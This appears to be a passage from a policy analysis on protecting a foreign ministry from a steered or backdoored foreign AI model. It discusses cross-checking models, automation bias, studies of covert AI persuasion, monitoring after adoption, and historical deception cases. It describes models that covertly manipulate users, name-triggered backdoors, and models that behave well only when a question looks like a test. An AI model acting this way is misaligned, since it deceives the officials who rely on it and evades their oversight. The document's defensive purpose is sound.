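If two models are each wrong 10 percent of the time, both will be wrong together 1 percent of the time if their errors are independent and 3.25 percent of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Checking one model against the other would expose 90 percent of its errors if the errors are independent and about 68 percent at the higher correlation.

The models in the experiment did worse than that, because they made more errors. Based on their written answers, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3 percent of the time. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

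Using readings of models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a second model from a different family helped only a little. By one method, pairs from different families had less correlated errors (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. By another method, that rate rose slightly. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a ministry should measure the pair it plans to use.

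The ministry can look for some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It can put a claim and its opposite to both models in separate conversations. For example, one statement could be that the neighbor has more artillery near the border than the ministry's own army, and the other that it has less. If both models accept both statements, each is wrong about at least one of them. In an example by Gorbett and colleagues, two models share ten errors in 100 pairs of statements, and this check reveals six. It misses the four where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. A model trained to mislead would probably be consistent in the same way, so the check is better at detecting confusion than deliberate steering.

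### How steering could reach a second model

These experiments measured ordinary mistakes. If a controller trains its own model to play down troop movements, that does not change a rival's model. A second model with a different controller should therefore be better at exposing deliberate steering than ordinary mistakes, as long as the steering cannot spread from one model to the other.

One way to mislead many models at once is to plant false stories on the web, where all developers collect text. Leading chatbots repeated the Russian network's stories, for example. Such stories can be a shared cause of error, as in the majority example, and they give a deceiver facing Jones's dilemma an easy way to reach several channels together.

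Two models may also share biases if one was trained on the other's answers. CrowdStrike found biases in a model derived this way and CTGT did not, so a ministry can't assume that biases do or don't carry over. It should at least avoid using a derived model to check the model it came from.

Two products may also share an undisclosed origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Before a ministry treats two models as independent sources, it can run a similar test by giving both several hundred hard questions with known answers and comparing their mistakes. Near-perfect agreement on wrong answers would be strong evidence that the models share an origin.

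### Choosing a second source

A rival state's model is probably the easiest strong second opinion to get. If the first model's controller is allied with the neighbor, a model from a country that distrusts both is likely to be biased in the opposite direction. Krishna and Morgan find that consulting two advisers always helps when their biases are opposed. But the rival's controller has its own interests, and the ministry's questions may now reach two foreign governments. Running both models at home keeps the questions from reaching either government.

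A domestic model will often be weaker than the foreign one, but it can still be a useful check. Suppose it accepts 30 percent of false claims while the foreign model accepts 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the domestic model exposes 70 percent of the foreign model's errors. This is slightly more than the 68 percent exposed by a rival model that is as accurate as the foreign one but whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 with the foreign model's. If the domestic model's errors have that same correlation, it exposes only about 36 percent. A weak model built on the foreign one's weights is therefore a poor check for the ministry, because it is less accurate and its errors are correlated with the foreign model's.

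The border alarms show how much even a weak check can help. Out of 1,000 alarms, the steered model reported 300 real threats and 300 false alarms as real, so the official relying on it alone decided correctly 700 times. Suppose a domestic model, which the controller cannot influence, judges each reported alarm correctly 70 percent of the time, and the official acts only when both models call it real. The official then acts on 210 real threats and 90 false alarms, and decides correctly 820 times, but misses 90 real threats, up from none.

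A controller that knew about the domestic model would do best to cut its false alarms from 300 to about 129, so that its reports were credible enough for the official to act on even when the domestic model disagreed. The ministry would then make the right decision about 871 times and would miss nothing. The domestic model would seldom change a decision, so an auditor might think it useless, but without it the controller could go back to 300 false alarms.

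Human experts know things that may never have been written down, such as how a particular general behaves under pressure. Their ideas may also vary more than models' do. A study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that models' responses on creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. That makes a few experienced diplomats a better source of missing options than a few more models. It helps to ask them for their own list rather than a review of the model's. In an experiment that Heuer describes, people who received a diagram of possible faults with some branches removed did not notice the gaps, although the missing items should have been easy to recognize. But experts are slow and expensive, and they stop being a separate source if they use the same model to prepare their opinions.

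The state's own collection, such as patrols, radar, intercepts and diplomats on the spot, is the best check on facts. Physical facts are hard to fake. In 1941 Germany planned a sham invasion of England, code-named SHARK, to hide its preparations against the Soviet Union. According to the Army's older manual, the story was not believable because only five landing barges and ten fishing boats were available to carry the supposed assault force. The ministry's patrol can count the neighbor's trucks, but it can't see why they are there, so the ministry may have only advisers to consult about intentions. Satellite pictures that the ministry buys from a company in the controller's country are not an independent channel.

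With a limited budget, the ministry should probably pay for its own observation of the few facts that would change a decision, and use a second model for the many questions that patrols and experts don't have time for.

### When the sources disagree

Most disagreements between two models will have causes other than steering. Suppose the controller steers 1 percent of the first model's answers, and the second model contradicts 80 percent of those. Suppose it also contradicts 15 percent of the unsteered answers, because one model is mistaken or the question is hard. Out of 10,000 answers, the ministry would see 80 disagreements caused by steering and 1,485 with other causes, so steering would account for about one in 20. The ministry can't investigate them all, but it can start with those where the first model's answer suits the controller and a checkable fact would settle the disagreement.

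Taking the majority view is a poor substitute for checking the disputed fact, since the one source that disagrees may be the only one the controller doesn't influence. Treating every disagreement as proof of deception is no better. Heuer warns that deception is an appealing explanation because it makes accidents and blunders look orderly, and that once an analyst assumes deception, almost any evidence can fit it.

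Soviet intelligence made that error during the same war. Its five best agents in Britain, recruited at Cambridge, supplied so much secret material that Moscow began to suspect it was too good to be true. Andrew recounts that in 1943 Moscow decided all five were part of a British double-cross operation. They were genuine, but Moscow did not accept this until a few months before D-Day.

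## Protecting the judgment of the officials who approve

Independent evidence protects the foreign ministry only if the official at the execution gate gives it weight. The official may rely on an automated adviser more than its reliability justifies, which researchers call automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting such an adviser even when it is more accurate than a human.

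### How far advice moves people who have the final say

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

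Participants switched their answer 23 percent of the time. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts the first answer in about half of all rounds, so they probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI switched 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people who knew a little about AI and fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. A one-day AI course could therefore make officials more likely to switch their answers on AI advice.

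Sorting aircraft in seconds is very different from weighing policy advice. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a closer test, in which 299 American Democrats and Republicans acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. Participants drafted a budget, discussed it with a chatbot that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral, and then submitted a final version. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points.

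The biased chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but emphasized different aspects of the choice, such as security or fairness. This selective framing worked on people who had already written down a decision and whose party loyalties conflicted with the chatbot's bias.

Officials may also use the model to draft the memo that justifies a decision. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favored one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. A follow-up with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same kind of shift with biased autocomplete. Its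 topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion so far. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In one experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

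In the same study, instructing models to supply facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to use storytelling or moral appeals. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. A small open-weight model that the researchers had adapted for persuasion was about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a controller would not need its best model to persuade officials. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would give fact-checkers errors to find, although a careful controller could keep to true statements.

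Conversation was also 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The ministry could therefore let its analysts question the model and give the approving official only a written recommendation. The official would then avoid the more persuasive format, although the analysts would still be exposed to it.

### Whether a warning helps

Few people notice an adviser's hidden aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional dilemmas, such as personal conflicts, 42.3 percent of decisions moved toward a harmful option after people talked with an assistant that secretly favored one, compared with 12.8 percent with a neutral assistant. The effect on financial decisions was also large, though the paper's figures for it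 are slightly inconsistent. More than three quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant still called it helpful.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants picked an e-book to keep from a catalog in which a randomly selected fifth of the titles were sponsored.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Correctly identified the promotion |
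|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Concealment reduced the chatbot's influence by about 20 points. A controller that must never be noticed would probably also have a smaller effect, though the hidden version still nearly doubled the sponsored share.

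The warning made no statistically significant difference, but with groups of this size, the result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a slight rise. Ignoring the labels may also have been reasonable, because a sponsored book can still be good. In the follow-up study of writing assistants, however, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift. In the budget experiment, people who recognized the chatbot's bias were swayed as much as those who didn't, though the groups were small.

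One kind of warning, showing people a chatbot's instructions, has reduced how much the chatbot persuades them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot about a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among participants who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw an "AI-generated" label. It rose by 6.3 points among those who also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

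A ministry can't quote secret instructions it has never seen, but it can add to the model's source label the action that the controller's government would probably prefer, such as "wants us to reinforce the post". The experiment suggests that this would be more useful than "AI-assisted", but half of the effect remained even when the disclosure was exact and certain. A guess would presumably do less, and a wrong guess would make officials suspicious of good advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that the notice's effect may weaken as people get used to it. Earlier research reviewed in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) similarly found that disclosure tends to change what people think of AI content more readily than what they do with it.

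### Whether trained staff do better

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public is a fair stand-in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment*. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as sex and practice scores.

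The cadets also responded to the adviser's credentials. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6), while the description made almost no difference to the public. This responsiveness is a reason to give trained officials accurate source labels, but it would also help a controller whose model has earned an excellent test record.

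Military training is a plausible explanation, but the study can't establish it. West Point selects its students, and the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The public got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets got 77 percent right. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A controller that wants the ministry to stay passive relies on those errors.

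Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that they did not trust AI uncritically. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions rose when its purpose was non-lethal, when a human kept some control and when there was international oversight. A gate provides human control, so it may make officers more willing to trust the advice that passes through it. However, the survey measured only attitudes, and participants in the persuasion experiments often trusted an adviser that was misleading them.

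None of these experiments had working diplomats or intelligence officers approve deliberately slanted foreign-policy advice. The best estimate from the cadets is that training might halve the problem when an official can check the answer by looking. There is little reason to expect as much when the official must judge what a neighboring government intends. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an adviser that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Officials may therefore scrutinize a model's most important advice less closely if the model is excellent on routine matters.

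### The surprise of October 1973

Expert analysts in Israeli military intelligence misjudged the risk of war in 1973. They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This belief, which Israelis later called "the Concept", rested on good evidence, including Egyptian documents from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons.

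Egypt reinforced the Concept by holding repeated exercises along the Suez Canal, so that each new concentration of troops looked routine. It presented the final build-up as another exercise and let it be known that officers could take leave for a pilgrimage to Mecca. An alarm in the spring had already led Israel to take expensive precautions, and no attack came. This strengthened the position of the intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, who had doubted there would be one.

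Israel had ample warning that fall. On September 25, King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Prime Minister Golda Meir and told her that Syria's army was in position to attack. In early October, a junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that the Egyptian exercise could be cover for war, but his superior did not pass them on. Aerial photographs showed an exceptional force on the canal, and the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. On October 5, military intelligence listed signs of an offensive but still rated the probability of war as low. Only a warning from Marwan that night persuaded the government to start calling up its reserves. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon.

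Israeli leaders had the authority to mobilize at any time, and they had several independent sources that contradicted the Concept. The official inquiry, led by Israel's Supreme Court president, Shimon Agranat, blamed much of the failure on intelligence officers' persistent adherence to the Concept. Historians still dispute how much Egyptian deception contributed to the failure, and whether Marwan was loyal to Israel, to Egypt or to himself. The Israelis had formed the Concept largely on their own, so Egypt only needed to give them reasons to keep believing it.

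Heuer argued that deception works best when it confirms what the target already thinks. A controller that wanted the ministry to ignore a real build-up would look for the ministry's own version of the Concept, perhaps a conviction that the neighbor never moves before the harvest, and have the model supply good evidence for it. The experiments described above mostly measure how far advice changes minds, so they would record no effect here.

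### Which remedies survive testing

An AI's advice can still sway officials who record their own judgment first. Participants in the aircraft and budget experiments all gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also answered first, judging whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. They changed their answer in 33 percent of trials where an AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3 percent where it agreed.

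These experiments don't show how far people would have moved without recording an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides a better test. In the study, 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a fallible AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did, though people liked them less.

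Investigators can also use the record to see how far, and in which direction, the advice moved each official. But officials have to record their first judgment before the model has influenced their thinking. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI went on to make the same errors when working alone. An official who has read the model's daily summaries for a year may write down a first judgment that already came from the model.

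Before approving a model's advice, an official can ask for the case against it. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found that people judged evidence about the death penalty more evenly when they asked themselves what they would have thought had the same study reached the opposite result. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help. Asking for the opposing case takes little effort and, unlike a record of changed opinions, also covers advice that agrees with the official's existing view. A person should write the case, because a steered model asked to argue against its own advice can choose weak arguments.

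**A devil's advocate or red team.** After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to challenge prevailing assessments. Similar teams exist elsewhere, but there is little controlled evidence on whether they improve forecasts. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found in the laboratory that groups produced better ideas when a member really disagreed than when a member was assigned to disagree. Israel had a real dissenter in Siman-Tov, but his papers needed a way to reach officials without going through his superior. A ministry can easily provide one by letting any analyst attach a dissent that nobody may remove before the official reads it.

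Heuer devised the **analysis of competing hypotheses** for the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst favors the explanation that the least evidence contradicts. In the border incident, fuel trucks fit both an attack and an exercise, so they don't help the analyst choose between the two. Canceled leave would count against an exercise.

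Tests of the technique have been disappointing. In an experiment by Lehner and colleagues (2008), it reduced the tendency to favor an initial belief only among people with no experience as analysts. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts who had just learned the technique were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no set method. In a related paper, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped some steps and that the technique might increase inconsistency and error.

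Steered advice would weaken the technique further, since a controller that selects the evidence decides what the table lists. The technique also gives most weight to evidence that contradicts an explanation, and a deceiver can supply such evidence. Egypt's offer of pilgrimage leave, for example, would have counted as evidence against war.

Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. A ministry can copy this by having three officials write down separate estimates. The gain will be smaller if all three have read the same slanted briefing.

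Extra time helps most when the official uses it to obtain a new fact. Israeli intelligence had days to think about the Egyptian build-up, and used them to explain it away. In the aircraft experiment, people followed advice slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and better-hidden aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Buçinca and colleagues also tested a design that made people wait.

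**Fewer approvals per reviewer.** An official with six hours for reviews can give 120 proposals three minutes each, or 12 proposals half an hour each. That arithmetic is the main argument for assigning fewer, because none of these experiments varied the workload. Even with a lighter load, reviewers may miss bad advice if it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading policy advice is a different task, but the ministry could guard against the same lapse by occasionally adding a deliberately flawed recommendation to the queue, withdrawing it before it takes effect, and telling the reviewer afterwards.

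### An approval form

The remedies worth keeping fit on one page. The form below applies them to a recommendation about the border post, which has 20 soldiers. The official fills in the first three lines before opening the model's advice.

| Line on the form | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. My estimate, with two colleagues' separate estimates | Chance of an attack this week: 30 percent (colleagues: 20 and 40) |
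| 2. What I would do now | Send a protest note and ask for a joint inspection |
| 3. What would change my mind | Confirmed combat troops within ten kilometers |
| 4. The model's recommendation | Send 80 more soldiers tonight |
| 5. Source grade, and what the controller probably wants | F3, foreign-controlled model; probably wants us to reinforce |
| 6. The claim it depends on, and who has checked it | A battalion moved up last night; nobody outside the model has confirmed this |
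| 7. Options it left out | The joint inspection |
| 8. Best case against, by a named colleague who doubts the advice | The neighbor exercises here every fall, and more troops could provoke a clash |
| 9. Dissents attached by analysts | One, from the border desk |
| 10. My new estimate, and the reason for any change | 55 percent, entirely because of the battalion |
| 11. Decision, including a decision not to act | Send a patrol to look for the battalion; send 60 soldiers under the standing plan; decide on the rest at 6 a.m. |

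Lines 5, 6 and 10 work together. If an official's estimate has moved in the direction the controller wants, and only the model supports the claim that moved it, someone should check the claim before the official approves anything hard to reverse. Here the official's estimate would have crossed the 50 percent threshold because of one unconfirmed sentence.

Line 8 covers the case that resembles 1973, in which the model agrees with the official and line 10 shows no change. It is the weakest part of the form because a busy colleague can fill it with a token objection. Nobody has tested the whole form, so a ministry should try it on old cases before relying on it.

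### What the form costs

If the form takes 40 minutes, 1,000 border alarms would take about 670 hours of one official's time, plus the colleagues' time. A ministry could spare that time over several years, but a military headquarters often could not. Kahn and colleagues report that US forces in the war against Iran used the Maven Smart System to give commanders, within minutes, information that once took hours or days. A 40-minute form would cancel much of that gain in speed.

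Officials who learn to doubt a model will also reject some good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Their own experiment probably greatly overstates how often people reject correct AI advice. It reports that cadets did so in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. The cadets would have received AI advice in about 524 of the easier rounds, and the paper analyzes 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Anyone who was already right and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

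The border alarms give a rough idea of when the form is worthwhile. Suppose it leads officials to reject half of the false alarms that a steered model passes off as real, but also one in ten of the real threats. With the steered model that reported 300 real threats and 300 false ones, right decisions would rise from 700 to 820 in 1,000. With an honest model, they would fall from 1,000 to 970. If p is the chance that the model is steered, the form improves the average result when

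120p > 30(1 − p)

which means when p is above 20 percent. If the ministry considers a missed threat three times as bad as a false alarm, the figure rises to 60 percent.

A ministry that puts the chance of steering at 10 percent would therefore lose more than it gained by using the full form for everything. Steering is more likely in the few disputes in which the controller has a strong interest, so the ministry should use the form there, particularly for actions that are hard to reverse. A source label and an ordinary signature are enough for a translation of a trade notice or a summary of fishing law.

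## Choosing what to ask and noticing compromise in use

A foreign ministry can avoid much of this work by deciding beforehand what its officials may ask a foreign-controlled model. The safest tasks are those whose results the ministry can check with much less effort than it would take to produce them. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check.

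*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) turns this comparison into a formula. Let W be the cost of doing a task oneself, A the cost of having the AI do it, and V the cost of checking the result. If the AI is right with probability p and the check catches a share f of its errors, delegating the task costs

A + V + (1 − p) × f × W

The last term accounts for the time spent redoing the task when the check finds an error. Suppose a translator needs 240 minutes for a long diplomatic note. Getting the model's version takes 2 minutes, and a second reader needs 40 minutes to check it. If 5 percent of the model's versions contain a serious error and the reader catches 90 percent of those, delegating takes about 53 minutes on average.

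By contrast, an analyst who needs two days to forecast the neighbor's intentions would need about as long to check the model's forecast, because both jobs mean reading the same evidence. Asking the model then saves time only if the analyst skips the check. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes the same point about research done largely by AI: "the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify".

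| Task | How the ministry can check the result | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program tests every step | Whether the statement proved is the one the ministry meant |
| Translation | A second reader compares the texts | Small changes of tone |
| Software | Tests and a security review | A flaw that no test sets off |
| Search of an archive | An official reads the passages found | Passages the model left out |
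| List of options | Diplomats write their own list | An option that nobody thought of |
| Forecast of a rival's intentions | An analyst repeats the work | Anything missing from the evidence both used |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls the top of this range "trustless" delegation, because the client does not have to trust whoever did the work.

The formula covers effort but not the harm done by errors that get through. It also works best for accidental errors. If a second reader always checks only the first fifth of each translation, a controller who learns this can alter the rest. If the reader instead checks a fifth of the sentences at random, they have a 20 percent chance of finding a single altered sentence. After ten such translations, they have an 89 percent chance of having found at least one.

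Random checks also help with searches. Suppose the model sorts intercepted messages and discards 10,000 as unimportant. If an official reads 300 of those at random and finds nothing important, the ministry can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the discarded messages are important. That could still leave almost 100 important messages unread, possibly including an order to attack.

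Officials can sometimes replace a question whose answer they can't check with one whose answer they can. They can ask the model what signs would distinguish an attack from an exercise, and send a patrol to look for them, instead of asking whether the neighbor will attack. The model may leave out the most telling sign, so the border desk should add signs of its own.

### Crypto AG

A product can work well for years while compromising its owner's security in a way that everyday use doesn't reveal. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. A customer's embassy could encrypt a cable, and the ministry at home could decrypt it intact. From 1970, however, the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a Washington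 Post investigation, describes the operation using the agencies' internal histories.

The machines encrypted each message with a stream of characters that was supposed to look random. In the 1960s Peter Jenks, an analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA), saw that an electronic machine could produce a stream that seemed random and endless but actually repeated. The repetition would let the NSA's computers find the pattern, while the customer's own machines could still read the message. The owners later required rigged designs to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and any weakness that was found to be easy to pass off as a mistake.

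Crypto AG also made secure versions for friendly governments, so a customer could learn little about its own machine from another customer's good report. American spies could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's messages. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) reports that the customers also included the South American dictatorships behind Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents.

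Some customers became suspicious, often because of what other governments did or said. Argentina concluded that its machines had helped the British in the 1982 Falklands War. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan publicly described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin, and Iran knew that Libya used the same equipment. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company because they suspected its ties to the West.

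Argentina nevertheless kept buying. Crypto AG sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician secretly working with the CIA and BND, who said that the NSA had probably broken an old speech scrambler but that the main product was still "unbreakable". Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, then resumed its purchases almost immediately. The publicity led at least six other countries to cancel or suspend contracts. But the company had bribed officials and spread rumors about its rivals, and many governments never got around to replacing their machines.

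The agencies that ran the operation wrote its histories and probably made it look better than it was. The case also differs from steered advice because Crypto AG's machines leaked messages and did not recommend anything. Their weakness was also easier to prove. Two of the company's engineers studied how one model of the machine worked and concluded that they could break its code by comparing 100 encrypted characters with the original text, whereas no such short test exists for political advice.

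A ministry can still learn from Argentina's mistake. If officials suspect their AI model, the supplier will probably offer a plausible technical explanation, which someone independent of the supplier should assess. Officials also need to check for patterns they won't notice in daily use, such as mistakes that tend to favor the model's controller.

### Disguising the question

The model or its host can steer advice about one border only if it recognizes that a question concerns that border. The ministry can try to hide this by withholding who is asking, which countries are involved and how much depends on the answer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly notes that tasks needing little context are easier to give to less trusted parties, while those needing a lot expose more private information.

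Suppose the ministry wants to ask this:

> Our post in the disputed valley has 20 soldiers. The neighbor moved a battalion to within ten kilometers last night. Should we send 80 more tonight?

An official could disguise it as a classroom exercise:

> Country A has 30 soldiers at a river crossing. Country B, which is stronger, has moved several hundred troops to within two hours' march. A treaty allows joint inspections. What could A do, and what evidence should change its choice?

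In this invented example, the model can no longer take into account that the neighbor holds military exercises every fall, that the valley has one road, or that the treaty requires a day's notice for an inspection. Its answer may be a useful list of options and signs to look for, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many soldiers to send. Officials have to add the missing details themselves.

Putting those particulars back into the question soon reveals the border. Suppose 300 borders might fit the question at first, and each added detail is true of one in five. After three details, only two or three borders besides the real one still fit, and after four, often none do. A question that arrives a few hours after a reported clash can reveal the border faster. The provider of a hosted model may also know the customer's account, language and network address.

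There seems to be no published test of how well current models can work out who is behind a disguised question, so the ministry should assume they are good at it. It can test its disguise by asking a few colleagues from other departments, and a different model running on its own machines, which border the question describes. If they guess correctly, the controller's model probably could too.

Disguising the names in a question works best against a simple trigger. If a backdoor in a downloaded model responds only to the valley's name, leaving out the name keeps the backdoor from activating. Disguise doesn't help against a model that recommends escalation in every crisis. But it might get an honest answer from a model that behaves well whenever a question looks like a test, because a question about countries A and B looks like one.

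Decoy questions keep the answers more relevant. An official could use an account with no visible link to the government to ask the same detailed question about ten real borders, including the ministry's own, and the ministry would discard the other nine answers. The host would not know which answer mattered. But the real names would still trigger a backdoor that responds to them, so decoys protect mainly against a host that intervenes while the model is in use.

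The ministry can also compare the answers to the plain and disguised questions. Some difference is normal because the disguised version has less information. If the model recommends a joint inspection to country A but never to the ministry, someone should find out why.

### Watching the model after adoption

The control over versions that Wei and Shu recommend also makes changes in a model's advice easier to interpret. If the version and the surrounding software are fixed and the advice still shifts, the cause must be the questions, the documents or events.

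A host can change its model without telling anyone, as Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 showed. The ministry should therefore repeat a set of matched questions every month, using enough of them to detect the smallest difference it cares about. It should replace some of the questions each time so the host cannot easily learn to recognize the set. The set should also include questions on disputes in which the controller has no interest. If the advice changes on those as well, an ordinary update is the more likely explanation.

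The ministry should also keep a log that compares advice with what happened later. The execution gate's log already records the model's version and the official's decision, but someone must later add whether each claim proved true and, if not, whom the error favored. The direction of the errors can be more informative than their number. Suppose the model makes 20 errors about the border, and 15 of them favor the controller. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, 15 or more would favor the controller only about 2 percent of the time.

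But accidental errors may not be evenly split. The model may exaggerate every threat, and its controller may happen to benefit from exaggeration here. If 60 percent of the model's errors are exaggerations even in disputes that don't concern the controller, chance would produce 15 or more exaggerations in 20 errors about 13 percent of the time. The ministry needs to compare the model's errors in both kinds of dispute before it accuses anyone.

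Outcomes can also be ambiguous. If the model warns of an attack, the ministry sends troops and no attack comes, either the warning was false or the troops deterred the neighbor. It is better to score smaller claims, such as whether the battalion was there.

Both methods can detect repeated steering, but they are much weaker against the enemy in Sobel's theory, who waits for a crisis before lying.

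### The Englandspiel

A warning sign is useless if the people who see it explain it away. During the Second World War, the British Special Operations Executive (SOE) parachuted agents into the German-occupied Netherlands to build a secret army. It gave its radio operators a security check, a deliberate error to include in every message. A captured operator could leave it out to warn London that the Germans were in control. The Dutch operator Huub Lauwers had instructions to garble every 16th letter, according to Time's *Operation North Pole*, a review of the memoir by Hermann Giskes, the German officer who ran the deception against SOE.

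The Germans arrested Lauwers on March 6, 1942, and persuaded him to transmit for them. TracesOfWar's *England game* reports that all 17 messages he had sent before his arrest contained the check. The staff who received his first message under German direction, on March 19, noticed that the check was missing and told SOE. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He postponed the next agent's arrival, but an agent still parachuted in before the end of the month, and Dutch policemen working for the Germans were there to arrest him.

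The Germans called the operation the Englandspiel, or England game, and by late 1942 they were running it over 12 radio links. Another captured operator, Han Jordaan, also left out his security check. London told him not to forget it again and asked him to teach a new operator how to use one. SOE made the same mistake in France. *SOE In France* (Bross, 1967), a review in the CIA's journal, quotes headquarters asking a captured operator, "Why have you forgotten security check?"

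SOE had some excuse, because weak transmitters garbled many messages and a check could be as small as one wrong letter. But staff investigated each missing check separately and never looked at them together. Suppose SOE had initially seen a 5 percent chance that the Germans controlled an operator. If free operators leave out the check in 10 percent of messages and captured ones in 90 percent, one omission raises that chance to 32 percent, a second to 81 percent and a third to more than 97 percent. Those figures assume that omissions are independent. A faulty radio could cause several in a row, but Lauwers had never left out the check before.

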